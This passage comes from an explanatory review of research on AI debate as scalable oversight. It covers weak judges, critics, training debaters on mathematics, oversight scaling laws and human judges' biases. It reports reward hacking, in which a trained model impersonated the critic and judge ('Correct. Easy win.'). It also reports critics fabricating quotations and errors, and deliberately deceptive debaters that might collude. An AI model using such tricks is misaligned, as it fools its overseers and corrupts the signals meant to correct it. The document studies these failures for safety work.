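The judges' checking may also have contributed little. On code, they did considerably worse when the critic was wrong, and *When does debate help a weak judge* suggests that they may mostly have been accepting the critic's view without scrutiny. The error rates fit this, since a supervisor who adopted the critic's verdict without using a judge would have done about as well in the three pairings where debate helped on code and logic. The critics in those pairings misjudged 10.7%, 9.1% and 21.9% of the answers, and the judges misjudged 12.1%, 8.3% and 19.3% after a full debate.

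That would be fine for improving a reward signal with a trustworthy critic. It is less reassuring for oversight, where the judge is supposed to protect against a mistaken or dishonest critic. The critics in these experiments had no reason to lie.

A stronger judge also gained less from debate. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model as judge on code, the consultancy score rose to 0.805 while the debate score stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3. Debate seems to need a judge that can follow the critique but can't find the flaw alone.

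### What the rebuttals added

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the pairings that benefited on code and logic. The judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of the questions. On code, rebuttals did change the smallest judge's verdicts, 104 from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, but its accuracy did not improve.

A single critique is also cheaper than a full debate. With the Gemini models, a critique cost about $0.13 per logic puzzle, including the verdict, compared with $0.49 for a full debate.

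The critique helped the judges more than a second voice alone did. Elasky and colleagues also gave the Qwen judges two consultants, each defending its own answer without seeing the other's. This did not significantly help the larger pair, and it lowered the smaller pair's score from 0.694 to 0.638. Two independent consultants had closed most of the gap with debate on the reading questions, where they could supply missing evidence from the story. Defending a second program does not help the judge find the bug in the first.

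These results concern verdicts on existing answers. Rebuttals might still matter in training, where a proposer that never has to reply to the critic might learn to behave differently.

### Keeping the most convincing of many answers

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, wanted to test with limited resources what happens when models are optimized harder to win. It sampled 50 answers to each question, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read the arguments and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer drew, say, ten answers and kept the one to which the judge gave the highest probability, or if the critic drew several critiques and kept the one that lowered that probability most.

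This stands in for training because it favours whatever wins. The researchers measured how often the selected answer was correct rather than how often the judge was right.

On coding problems, judge hacking appeared when there was no critic. As the proposer chose among more answers, its chance of approval rose but its accuracy fell. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. On a set of easier ARC puzzles, choosing among answers raised accuracy by 20 points even without a critic. On mathematical proofs written in Lean, a critic helped, but a rebuttal made the selected proofs less accurate, and giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

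Making the critic choose its most damaging critique did not measurably improve results on average. This matters for the 2018 proposal, which relies on both sides improving together. In a follow-up analysis posted with the results, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the harshest one.

The evidence is thin. The first set had only 28 questions, ten of them on coding, all chosen because Sonnet 4.6 solved them at most 60% of the time. A second set of 30 questions showed similar trends. The debaters alone cost about $500 per question, which would explain the small sample. Choosing among sampled outputs is also much weaker than reinforcement learning, and it does not let a model carry a trick that worked on one question over to the next.

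In one published example, the judge may also have understood little of the problem. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree, and it used a formula that happened to fit the sample case. For a tree with two branches of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end, one to return, and an average of three more to reach the other end. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails, but its own answer was also wrong.

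This judge had to answer with a single word, so it had no room to work through the calculation. When the researchers let it reason before answering, the coding results changed little, except that the proposer did better without a critic.

This critic had to attack every answer, including correct ones, unlike the critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Rebuttals may have been more useful here on code and logic because a proposer with a correct answer always had a false accusation to reply to.

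### As the gap in ability grows

The judges and debaters in these experiments were usually models of similar ability from the same family. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens when the overseer is much weaker. They set models with a wide range of abilities against one another in four games and measured how often the overseer won. The overseer had to judge a debate, find the hidden killer in Mafia, find a deliberate flaw in a program, or find ways to stop an AI escaping in a simulated crisis.

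The measure of general ability was each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. A 400-point difference means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. At that gap, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for flawed programs and 9.4% for the simulated crisis. The rates fall further for stronger systems, although the rate for debate levels off near 50%.

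Debate has a higher success rate than the other games mostly because of its rules. A judge choosing between two sides is right half the time by guessing, as Engels and colleagues point out, but a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. So a success rate of 51.7% means the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate.

The estimates at 400 points are extrapolated from fitted lines, because the models' ratings spanned only 274 points. They also assume that developers can bridge the gap in several steps, with each model that passes inspection helping to oversee a slightly stronger one, and that developers choose the best number of steps for each game.

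More encouragingly, the slopes of those lines show that in most of the debate tests, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues expected this, because a more persuasive liar also faces a more persuasive opponent. The test used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and in one dataset neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

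### Letting the two models reach agreement

A weak judge that cannot follow an argument between two strong models might do better to let them settle it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues selected 620 expert-level questions on which two models had given different answers and exactly one was right. In the cooperative version, the models identify the point on which their disagreement depends, then each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns. In the debate version, each must defend its original answer to the end.

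The judges, GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma-3-4B, did much better with the cooperative version:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.6% |

The comparison counts against debate. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing by coin toss would have scored 50%. Judges also did worse with debate than when they heard two experts who never read each other's arguments, so the exchange seems to have confused the judges on these questions.

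These results are weaker evidence that the cooperative method lets a weak judge supervise. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. The final answer therefore depended almost entirely on which model switched to the other's answer. A supervisor who knew which model was generally stronger could have done slightly better by skipping the discussion and trusting that model's first answer.

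Discussion also lowered accuracy for some pairs. On the hardest set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 63.6% of the time before it spoke to GPT-4o, but the judges were right only about 38% of the time afterwards. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 as consultants, however, discussion averaged 67.6% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for the stronger model alone.

Both lines of evidence suggest that the weakest judges struggle to use arguments. Cooperation helped most when the judge was weakest, and with stronger judges debate did about three points better. Elasky and colleagues likewise found no benefit from debate for Qwen3-4B.

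The two approaches are also more similar than their names suggest. Michael described the format used by Elasky and colleagues as a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. Their positive results therefore provide little evidence about whether a judge can cope with a debater determined to defend a falsehood.

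The cooperative method is even less useful in that case, because it assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. A dishonest model could hold its position until the honest one gave in, and the judge would then see two experts in agreement. In a debate, the honest model at least has to keep stating its objection. Jiang, Chen and colleagues argue that debate is similarly vulnerable to dishonest models, but they tested neither method with a model trying to deceive.

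## Training a model by debate at Google DeepMind

Most debate experiments have used models that were not trained to win, and the very small models that Guan and Hou did train learned little. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a much more capable model through debates about competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. They tested whether a critic would stop the model from learning to fool the judge. The critic largely prevented this, but only after they limited how much it could write.

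### An earlier attempt with reading questions

Two years earlier, Arnesen and colleagues had published the first evidence that training models to win debates could make a judge more accurate. Their debaters, versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, argued about hard QuALITY questions on stories the judge could not see. The team fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on people's verdicts from earlier debates. Without this fine-tuning, it was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

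The debater first learned from transcripts of earlier debates. It then wrote two versions of each speech and continued the debate from each. Training made it more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident in its side. The fully trained debater beat the version from before this stage in 82.5% of their debates. When it debated a copy of itself, the judge was about four percentage points more accurate than with the earlier version (*p* < 10⁻⁶), even though nobody had told the debater which answers were correct.

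Training a consultant in the same way made it more persuasive but had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy. By the end of training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as at the start, while the consultant quoted less and mostly repeated itself. The debater's new habits also worked on a second judge, GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training, but the consultant's worked much less well on it. Training against an opponent therefore seems to have made the model rely more on evidence and less on the quirks of one judge.

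However, Arnesen and colleagues assigned the model an answer to defend, so it learned to argue for whichever one it received. Their experiment shows that training can improve a judge's verdicts, but it can't show whether training by debate makes a model's own answers correct more often, which was the aim of the 2018 proposal.

### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answers. They used the proposer-and-critic format on a private set of problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The proposer, Alice, writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic, Bob, writes a short critique of it. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct.

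One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both Alice and Bob, with different instructions for each role. It reasons privately before writing anything the others can see. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems the team had set aside for testing. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

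The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of verdicts that accept the answer, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight accept it, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. A single verdict would give Alice either 1 or 0, so averaging eight makes the reward less dependent on chance, but it doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake all eight times. Bob earns more when the judge rejects the answer, even if it is correct, so he has no reason to be fair to it.

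Alice and Bob share one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so every training step changes both roles. This saves memory, but improvement in one role could interfere with the other. For each problem, the training program picks one turn, has the model write several versions of it, and plays each version through to a verdict. It compares either several solutions to the same problem or several critiques of the same solution.

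After training, only Alice's first answer matters. Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that Bob may lie, as long as the pressure he puts on Alice makes her answers more accurate.

They compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, which rewards the model for an AI judge's approval. The judge saw Alice's solution, but there was no critic. The upper reference was reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares Alice's final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For debate and the baseline, they used the key only to measure results. The upper reference is imperfect, because a lucky answer from bad reasoning still earns a reward of 1. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that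 satisfy an automatic checker while avoiding the reasoning its designers wanted.

### Measuring whether the judge has been fooled

To tell whether rising approval came from better mathematics or better persuasion, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It depends on four counts. *TP* is the number of correct answers that the judge accepts and *FN* the number of correct answers that it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong answers that it accepts and *TN* the number of wrong answers that it rejects. Then

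MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and about 0 if the verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. Suppose a model produces 100 answers, of which 70 are correct:

| | Correct answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
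| Before training | 63 | 6 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Alice learns to persuade the judge | 68 | 24 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Bob learns to persuade the judge | 35 | 1 | 64% | 0.45 |

In the second row, approval rises from 69% to 92%, although the model is no better at mathematics. Much of the damage would be missed if only accuracy were measured. The coefficient also falls in the third row, where the judge is too harsh.

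The judge does not change during training, so if its verdicts get worse, the cause must be what the model has learned to write. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat a falling coefficient as a sign of reward hacking. The coefficient can also fall because the model gets more answers right. If the model in the first row improved until 90 of its 100 answers were correct, and the judge still accepted 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the coefficient would drop to 0.56. But between 65% and 75% correct, roughly the range in this experiment, the same judge's coefficient would fall only from 0.70 to 0.68.

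### The peak and what came after it

At its best, the model trained by debate solved 74.7% of the test problems. The baseline reached 72.6%, and the model trained with the answer key reached 77.3%. The key was therefore worth 4.7 percentage points more than the judge's unaided approval, and debate gained 2.1 of those points without it:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

Kenton and colleagues describe this result as debate recovering 45% of the performance gap. The figure is fragile because it is the ratio of two small differences, and the reference comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. The baseline result combines three runs, and the debate result combines four. The team calculates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges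 that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The team gives more weight to what happened after the peak. The baseline's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while its reward kept rising and the judge's MCC steadily declined. Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed close to its peak, and the MCC held up for much longer. On mathematics, a developer could test the baseline against the answer key at regular intervals and keep the best version. On a task without a key, the developer would see only the reward, which kept rising as the model got worse, and couldn't tell which version was best. A method that stays near its peak is then more useful than one that peaks slightly higher and then declines.

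Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The team cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two roles in balance. Only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they do not show how long a baseline that learned as slowly would have lasted. Slower learning would not by itself explain the higher peak, though.

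Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, which led to faster hacking because the judge's preferences often had little to do with correctness. In the other, Alice had to write short numbered steps, and accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. In preliminary trials, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than the baseline. Arcadia Alignment had found no measurable benefit from optimising the critic, but with reinforcement learning a proposer can discover what a fixed critic misses and exploit it on every problem.

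### What the model learned to write

One problem shows what went wrong in the baseline. A boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary always types the one on top. By lunchtime, letter 8 has been typed. In how many different orders could the secretary type the remaining letters?

Alice reasoned that any combination of letters 1 to 7 might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 would come first in each. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If letters 2 and 5 remain, for example, the possible orders are 5-2, 9-5-2, 5-9-2 and 5-2-9. Counting all the cases this way gives 704.

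After reaching 128, Alice's solution went on to invent comments from Bob, saying he could find no flaws, and from the judge, saying the argument was easy to follow. It also included the words "Correct. Easy win." The real judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted the answer. Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of the baseline's solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. During that training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

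Such tricks work on almost any problem, which may be why they spread so easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from the answer key did much worse on new problems than on those it had trained on. The baseline's reward carried over better to new problems. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

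With a critic, Alice did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts or declared the problem flawed in some solutions. Bob often found real gaps. One problem required finding the smallest possible product of two quantities that add up to 8. Alice showed that one of them must be at least 3.62 and assumed that it could equal 3.62. Bob objected that an equation underlying the problem would then have only one real solution, but it must have three. The judge confirmed this and rejected the answer. The quantity cannot go below about 3.81, so the smallest product is about 15.97, not Alice's 15.86.

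The judge has to decide whether an answer is correct, and refuting a step in the argument for it does not always settle that, because bad reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may then itself need to solve the problem, which loses part of the benefit debate should have in theory.

The team matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob to see whether the roles were still improving. Bob seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and Alice at about 40%. Training showed no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had listed as a risk of self-play. Bob was capable of improving further. In a separate test, the team froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key, and Bob learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When the reward instead depended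 on bringing the judge to the right verdict, Bob improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

### A weaker judge and an extra reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. They also added a longer format in which Alice replies to Bob's critique before the judge decides.

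The baseline model hacked the weakened judge fastest. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable longer with a critique, and longest with a critique and a reply. The model's accuracy was also lowest in the baseline and highest with both. With a reply, accuracy under the weakened judge came close to accuracy under the standard judge without a reply. In preliminary trials with the standard judge, adding a reply brought no benefit.

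Elasky and colleagues had also found that rebuttals were of little use. The results are compatible if a reply matters mainly when the judge cannot recognize a bad critique without help. In one debate, Alice correctly solved a problem about two numbers *x* and *y* with *xʸ* = *yˣ*. Bob named no error and only urged the judge to look hard at one piece of calculus. Alice replied that the calculation was standard and restated it, and the judge accepted the solution.

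Most of the exchanges were less orderly. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. Alice responded with accusations, some of her text in capitals. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it had both sides' arguments. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative positive sign for longer debates, but admit that the later turns were not what they had hoped for.

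### Players with instructions to mislead

In another test, Alice started with instructions to reach a wrong final answer and make it convincing. In some runs, Bob also had instructions to steer the judge to the wrong verdict by defending Alice's errors and attacking correct solutions. At first Alice obeyed, but sometimes clumsily, as in one solution that included the sentence "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

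Training overrode Alice's instructions. Accuracy began much lower than usual but reached a similar peak in each format, and the judge again stayed more reliable under debate than under the baseline. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error. Bob followed instructions for longer. With the weakened judge, Bob was still making up arithmetic errors late in training, and the judge still believed many of them. Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic.

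The team describes this as a fairly mild test. The reward worked against Alice's instruction from the start, and an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to overcome than a deceptive habit learned in earlier training. Two copies of a model with such a habit might also cooperate with each other. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting debate training before a model has any such tendency.

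### Why the critic needed a word limit

Speaking second gives Bob an advantage, because Bob can fit the critique to Alice's solution, while Alice must write a solution that can withstand any critique. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to side with longer arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

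Alice learns from the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers. If the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, that difference is 0.6. If a long-winded critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything, so that it accepts 3% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, the difference shrinks to 0.01 and Alice has very little to learn from.

Instructions did not prevent this kind of behaviour. The standard prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training Bob often did so, but by the end rarely conceded anything. Another prompt asked for the strongest case against Alice and led to the same behaviour, including quibbles such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

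Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits worked about equally well, although at 150 words Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. They conclude that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players.

In the two-turn format nobody replies to Bob, so the hundred-word limit is the main protection against dishonest critiques, but it also restricts honest ones. A hundred words are enough to point out a wrong sign, but perhaps not to explain why a long argument misses one of its cases. If Bob can't explain such an error clearly within the limit, the judge may accept the solution, and training will then reward Alice for the error.

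### A judge that gets worse while answers get better

At about the same time, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics and made a similar set of comparisons. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With a small Llama model as judge, debate finished between a baseline without a critic and training on checked answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree at first and attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

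The proposer improved even as the judge got worse. This is possible because training can keep improving the answers as long as the judge accepts correct solutions sufficiently more often than wrong ones. A judge who accepts 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones makes many mistakes, but a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results mainly to differences in data and models. Wells and colleagues used a Qwen model and a well-known set of problems that it could mostly solve, and mostly judge correctly, before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments, to leave it room to improve. Some of the later gain may therefore have come from the model learning to fit its solutions within that limit.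 The Google DeepMind team used harder problems, which its model could not reliably solve or criticise at the start. It also used more capable models and adjusted all of their weights.

The length of the critiques may matter as much. The critic in Wells and colleagues' experiment could write several hundred words, compared with at most 150 at Google DeepMind. When Kenton and colleagues removed their limit, their critic came to dominate too. Both experiments therefore indicate that a trained critic will exploit a weak judge if it can. Their results differ mainly in how much this harms the proposer, and the evidence from Wells and colleagues is weaker on that point because their main comparison used one random seed.

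### Tasks without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could check the results, but debate training is meant for tasks where nobody can check them. They warn that on such tasks a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive. If Bob raises a false objection to a calculation, a careful judge can work through the step and dismiss it. But if Alice has summarised a long report in 200 words, Bob can always truthfully object that the summary leaves something out, and the judge has to decide whether the omission matters, which can't be settled by calculation.

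The answer key also helped the team design the experiment, because they could see that accuracy collapsed when critiques were long and that a length limit prevented this. Developers without a key would still have noticed Bob winning almost every debate, and could have caught the impersonations by reading the baseline's solutions. But they would have found it harder to notice a slow decline in accuracy, or to tell whether a limit was so tight that it blocked good objections. They could choose a limit using mathematics problems and then apply it elsewhere, but a critique of a research plan may need more room than a critique of an equation.

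Models may also be more likely to hack on difficult tasks. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, taught small models some known tricks and then trained them against AI judges. The models exploited the judges on hard problems but not on easy ones. On a hard problem, a successful trick may be the only one of several attempts that earns a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. Many tasks without an answer key are hard in this sense, so protection against hacking is more valuable there, but the critic also has more hacking to guard against.

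*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes an alternative to rewarding the critic for winning. The critic earns its reward when it identifies a real weakness, the writing model acts on the criticism, and the text improves in that respect. It therefore gains less from condemning good work. But an AI judge decides whether the text has improved, so the critic could still learn to exploit the judge's errors.

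Kenton and colleagues propose to study tasks of this kind by training a small model with a small judge and measuring the results with a more powerful judge not used in training. This would reveal when the model exploits weaknesses that only the small judge has. But if both judges share a preference, such as one for confident writing, the model could learn to satisfy it and the measured quality would rise.

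## How people judge AI debates, and where they go wrong

The judge in the Google DeepMind experiments was a language model, but the 2018 proposal relies on human verdicts. Anything that misleads people would therefore affect training, and Irving and colleagues did not know whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

The reading experiments reveal little about how judges' prior opinions affect their decisions, because a judge who has never seen a story has no opinion about it to defend. Real supervisors will usually have an opinion on the question they are judging. They will also have some idea of how reliable the AI is, and they may find long or scholarly-sounding arguments more convincing than they should. Four teams have studied these influences since 2025.

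### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose topics on which many people have made up their minds. They asked people in the United States with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some judges took part in a debate with two GPT-4o advisers, and others in a consultancy with one.

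Judges were 4% to 10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the two subjects, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. On the COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2%, while sceptical judges gained 4.7%.

Mainstream judges started closer to the truth than sceptics, yet gained more from debate, probably because having a single adviser (consultancy) affects the two groups differently. An adviser arguing for a falsehood can talk a mainstream judge out of a correct belief, while one arguing for the truth can correct a sceptic, so consultancy tends to hurt mainstream judges and help sceptics. With a single adviser, mainstream judges' odds of reaching the right verdict were only 0.70 times those of sceptics, although one would expect them to be higher. With two advisers, the groups did about equally well. These differences between the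 groups are not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13 for the test of whether debate changed the gap), so the uneven benefit may be partly chance.

The advisers also argued mostly from evidence. Rahman and colleagues had two models label the persuasive strategies in each exchange. The most common by far was presenting conflicting evidence, which debaters did on about two thirds of the claims. They rarely told stories, appealed to empathy or tried to build rapport. The judges did well against these advisers, but the study doesn't show how they would do against advisers that had learned to argue in other ways.

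The team also tried AI judges. When GPT-4o played a person with a participant's age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs, it judged 78.5% of debates correctly, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a role. Rahman and colleagues see potential in this approach for supervising advanced models. However, GPT-4o's training data included a great deal about COVID-19, so it may have recalled some answers without weighing the arguments, and a supervisor can't rely on such recall when the question is new.

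### The same judge before and after

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, each pair with one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement is that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it was about exploratory research. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to believe the false statement.

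The team recruited 507 people online and divided them among five conditions, so that about half of each condition began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each person judged one debate. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns a side and at most 100 words a turn. Judges chose a statement and gave their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the debate.

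Before the debate, 41.3% of judges were right, and afterwards 57.6% were (*p* = 0.028). These percentages imply an increase from 38 to 53 of 92 judges. Debate corrected far more judges than it misled. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but judges became more confident.

This is the cleanest evidence so far that people who start with a mistaken view can learn the truth from an AI debate, but it is fragile. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and people who guess and happen to do badly will, on average, do better when asked again. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had less room for this kind of recovery. In the final verdicts alone, debate leads by nine points, but with about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

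Another group of judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after reading about supersonic flight policy in the 1970s, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed the judge's beliefs about supersonic aircraft in general, it should help with this question too. These judges' accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, almost the same as that of judges who answered the question they had read about. But the later figure is compatible with anything from 49% to 67%, so the debate may not have helped them with the new question.

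Judges' confidence after a debate helped predict whether their verdicts were right. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges from two of the debate conditions, who were right 61.3% of the time. Accuracy was 74% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and 75% among those with a confidence of at least 85. A supervisor could set aside the less confident verdicts, but the stricter threshold would keep only 27.6% of all verdicts, and a quarter of those would still be wrong.

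The results for model judges went in several directions. These are the figures for models without any instruction about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate but could still be misled by it. They differ from the human judges in prior knowledge as well as ability, so the comparison cannot show that people are better at weighing arguments.

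Carro and colleagues told models to adopt a true or a false belief about the topic. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%, when the belief was true, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro could be corrected to some extent, as its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief. These numbers are hard to interpret, because the instructions asked the model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to revise that view if the debate gave good reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may only have been following the first of these instructions.

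### Trusting a model that is usually right

Unlike the consultants in these experiments, the models people ordinarily consult are right more often than not, and people know it. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that a supervisor who sees the model's answer first is prone to both.

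They began by going back over an encouraging result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that people who could chat with a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model could alone. This looks like successful oversight, but there is a simpler way to get it. Suppose the model is right on 60% of questions, and a person knows the answer to 30% of them for certain. If she answers those herself and copies the model on the rest, and the model is no better or worse on the ones she doesn't know, the pair is right

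0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%

of the time. That beats both of them, and she has not assessed any of the model's answers. On harder questions, where she knows nothing for certain, the pair is exactly as good as the model and she catches none of its mistakes.

The transcripts give this explanation some support. On exam-style general-knowledge questions, people who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended with the wrong one had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Part of the reason may be that hard questions led to longer conversations. But the pattern disappeared on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read. That is what one would expect if the pattern came from people answering what they already knew, since they could hardly have known the answers to these questions.

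Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment in which 192 people each answered four two-option questions. The questions came from contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5, and half also saw a short argument from the model for each answer, in effect a debate with one turn per side. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who only had the chat were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had copied the model's answers, and people who also saw the arguments were right 73% of the time.

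So the arguments gave no overall advantage, although they did help on the questions that the model got wrong. Both can be true because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. For example, if the arguments led people to reject 12 more of every 100 wrong answers but also 4 more of every 100 right ones, the gain and the loss would cancel. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off with model judges in 2024.

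The main experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks, reading GPT-4's answer to each one and then researching it online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that were meant to help them work out whether its answer was right. The list gave no overall advantage. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong.

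That last finding is the most troubling for oversight, since the participants were committed and had the whole internet to check against. It concerns checking in general more than debate, because nobody in the main experiment argued against the model's answer and neither experiment included replies, a limitation that Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. The team planned the study to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller one. The models also date from 2023, and people may find newer models' mistakes harder to spot.

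### When the style of an argument moves the verdict

A debate could improve on a single adviser and still reward the wrong things. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories that each had one guilty suspect. Two AI debaters each accused a different suspect. Judges who had not read the story saw three speeches from each side and named the culprit, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

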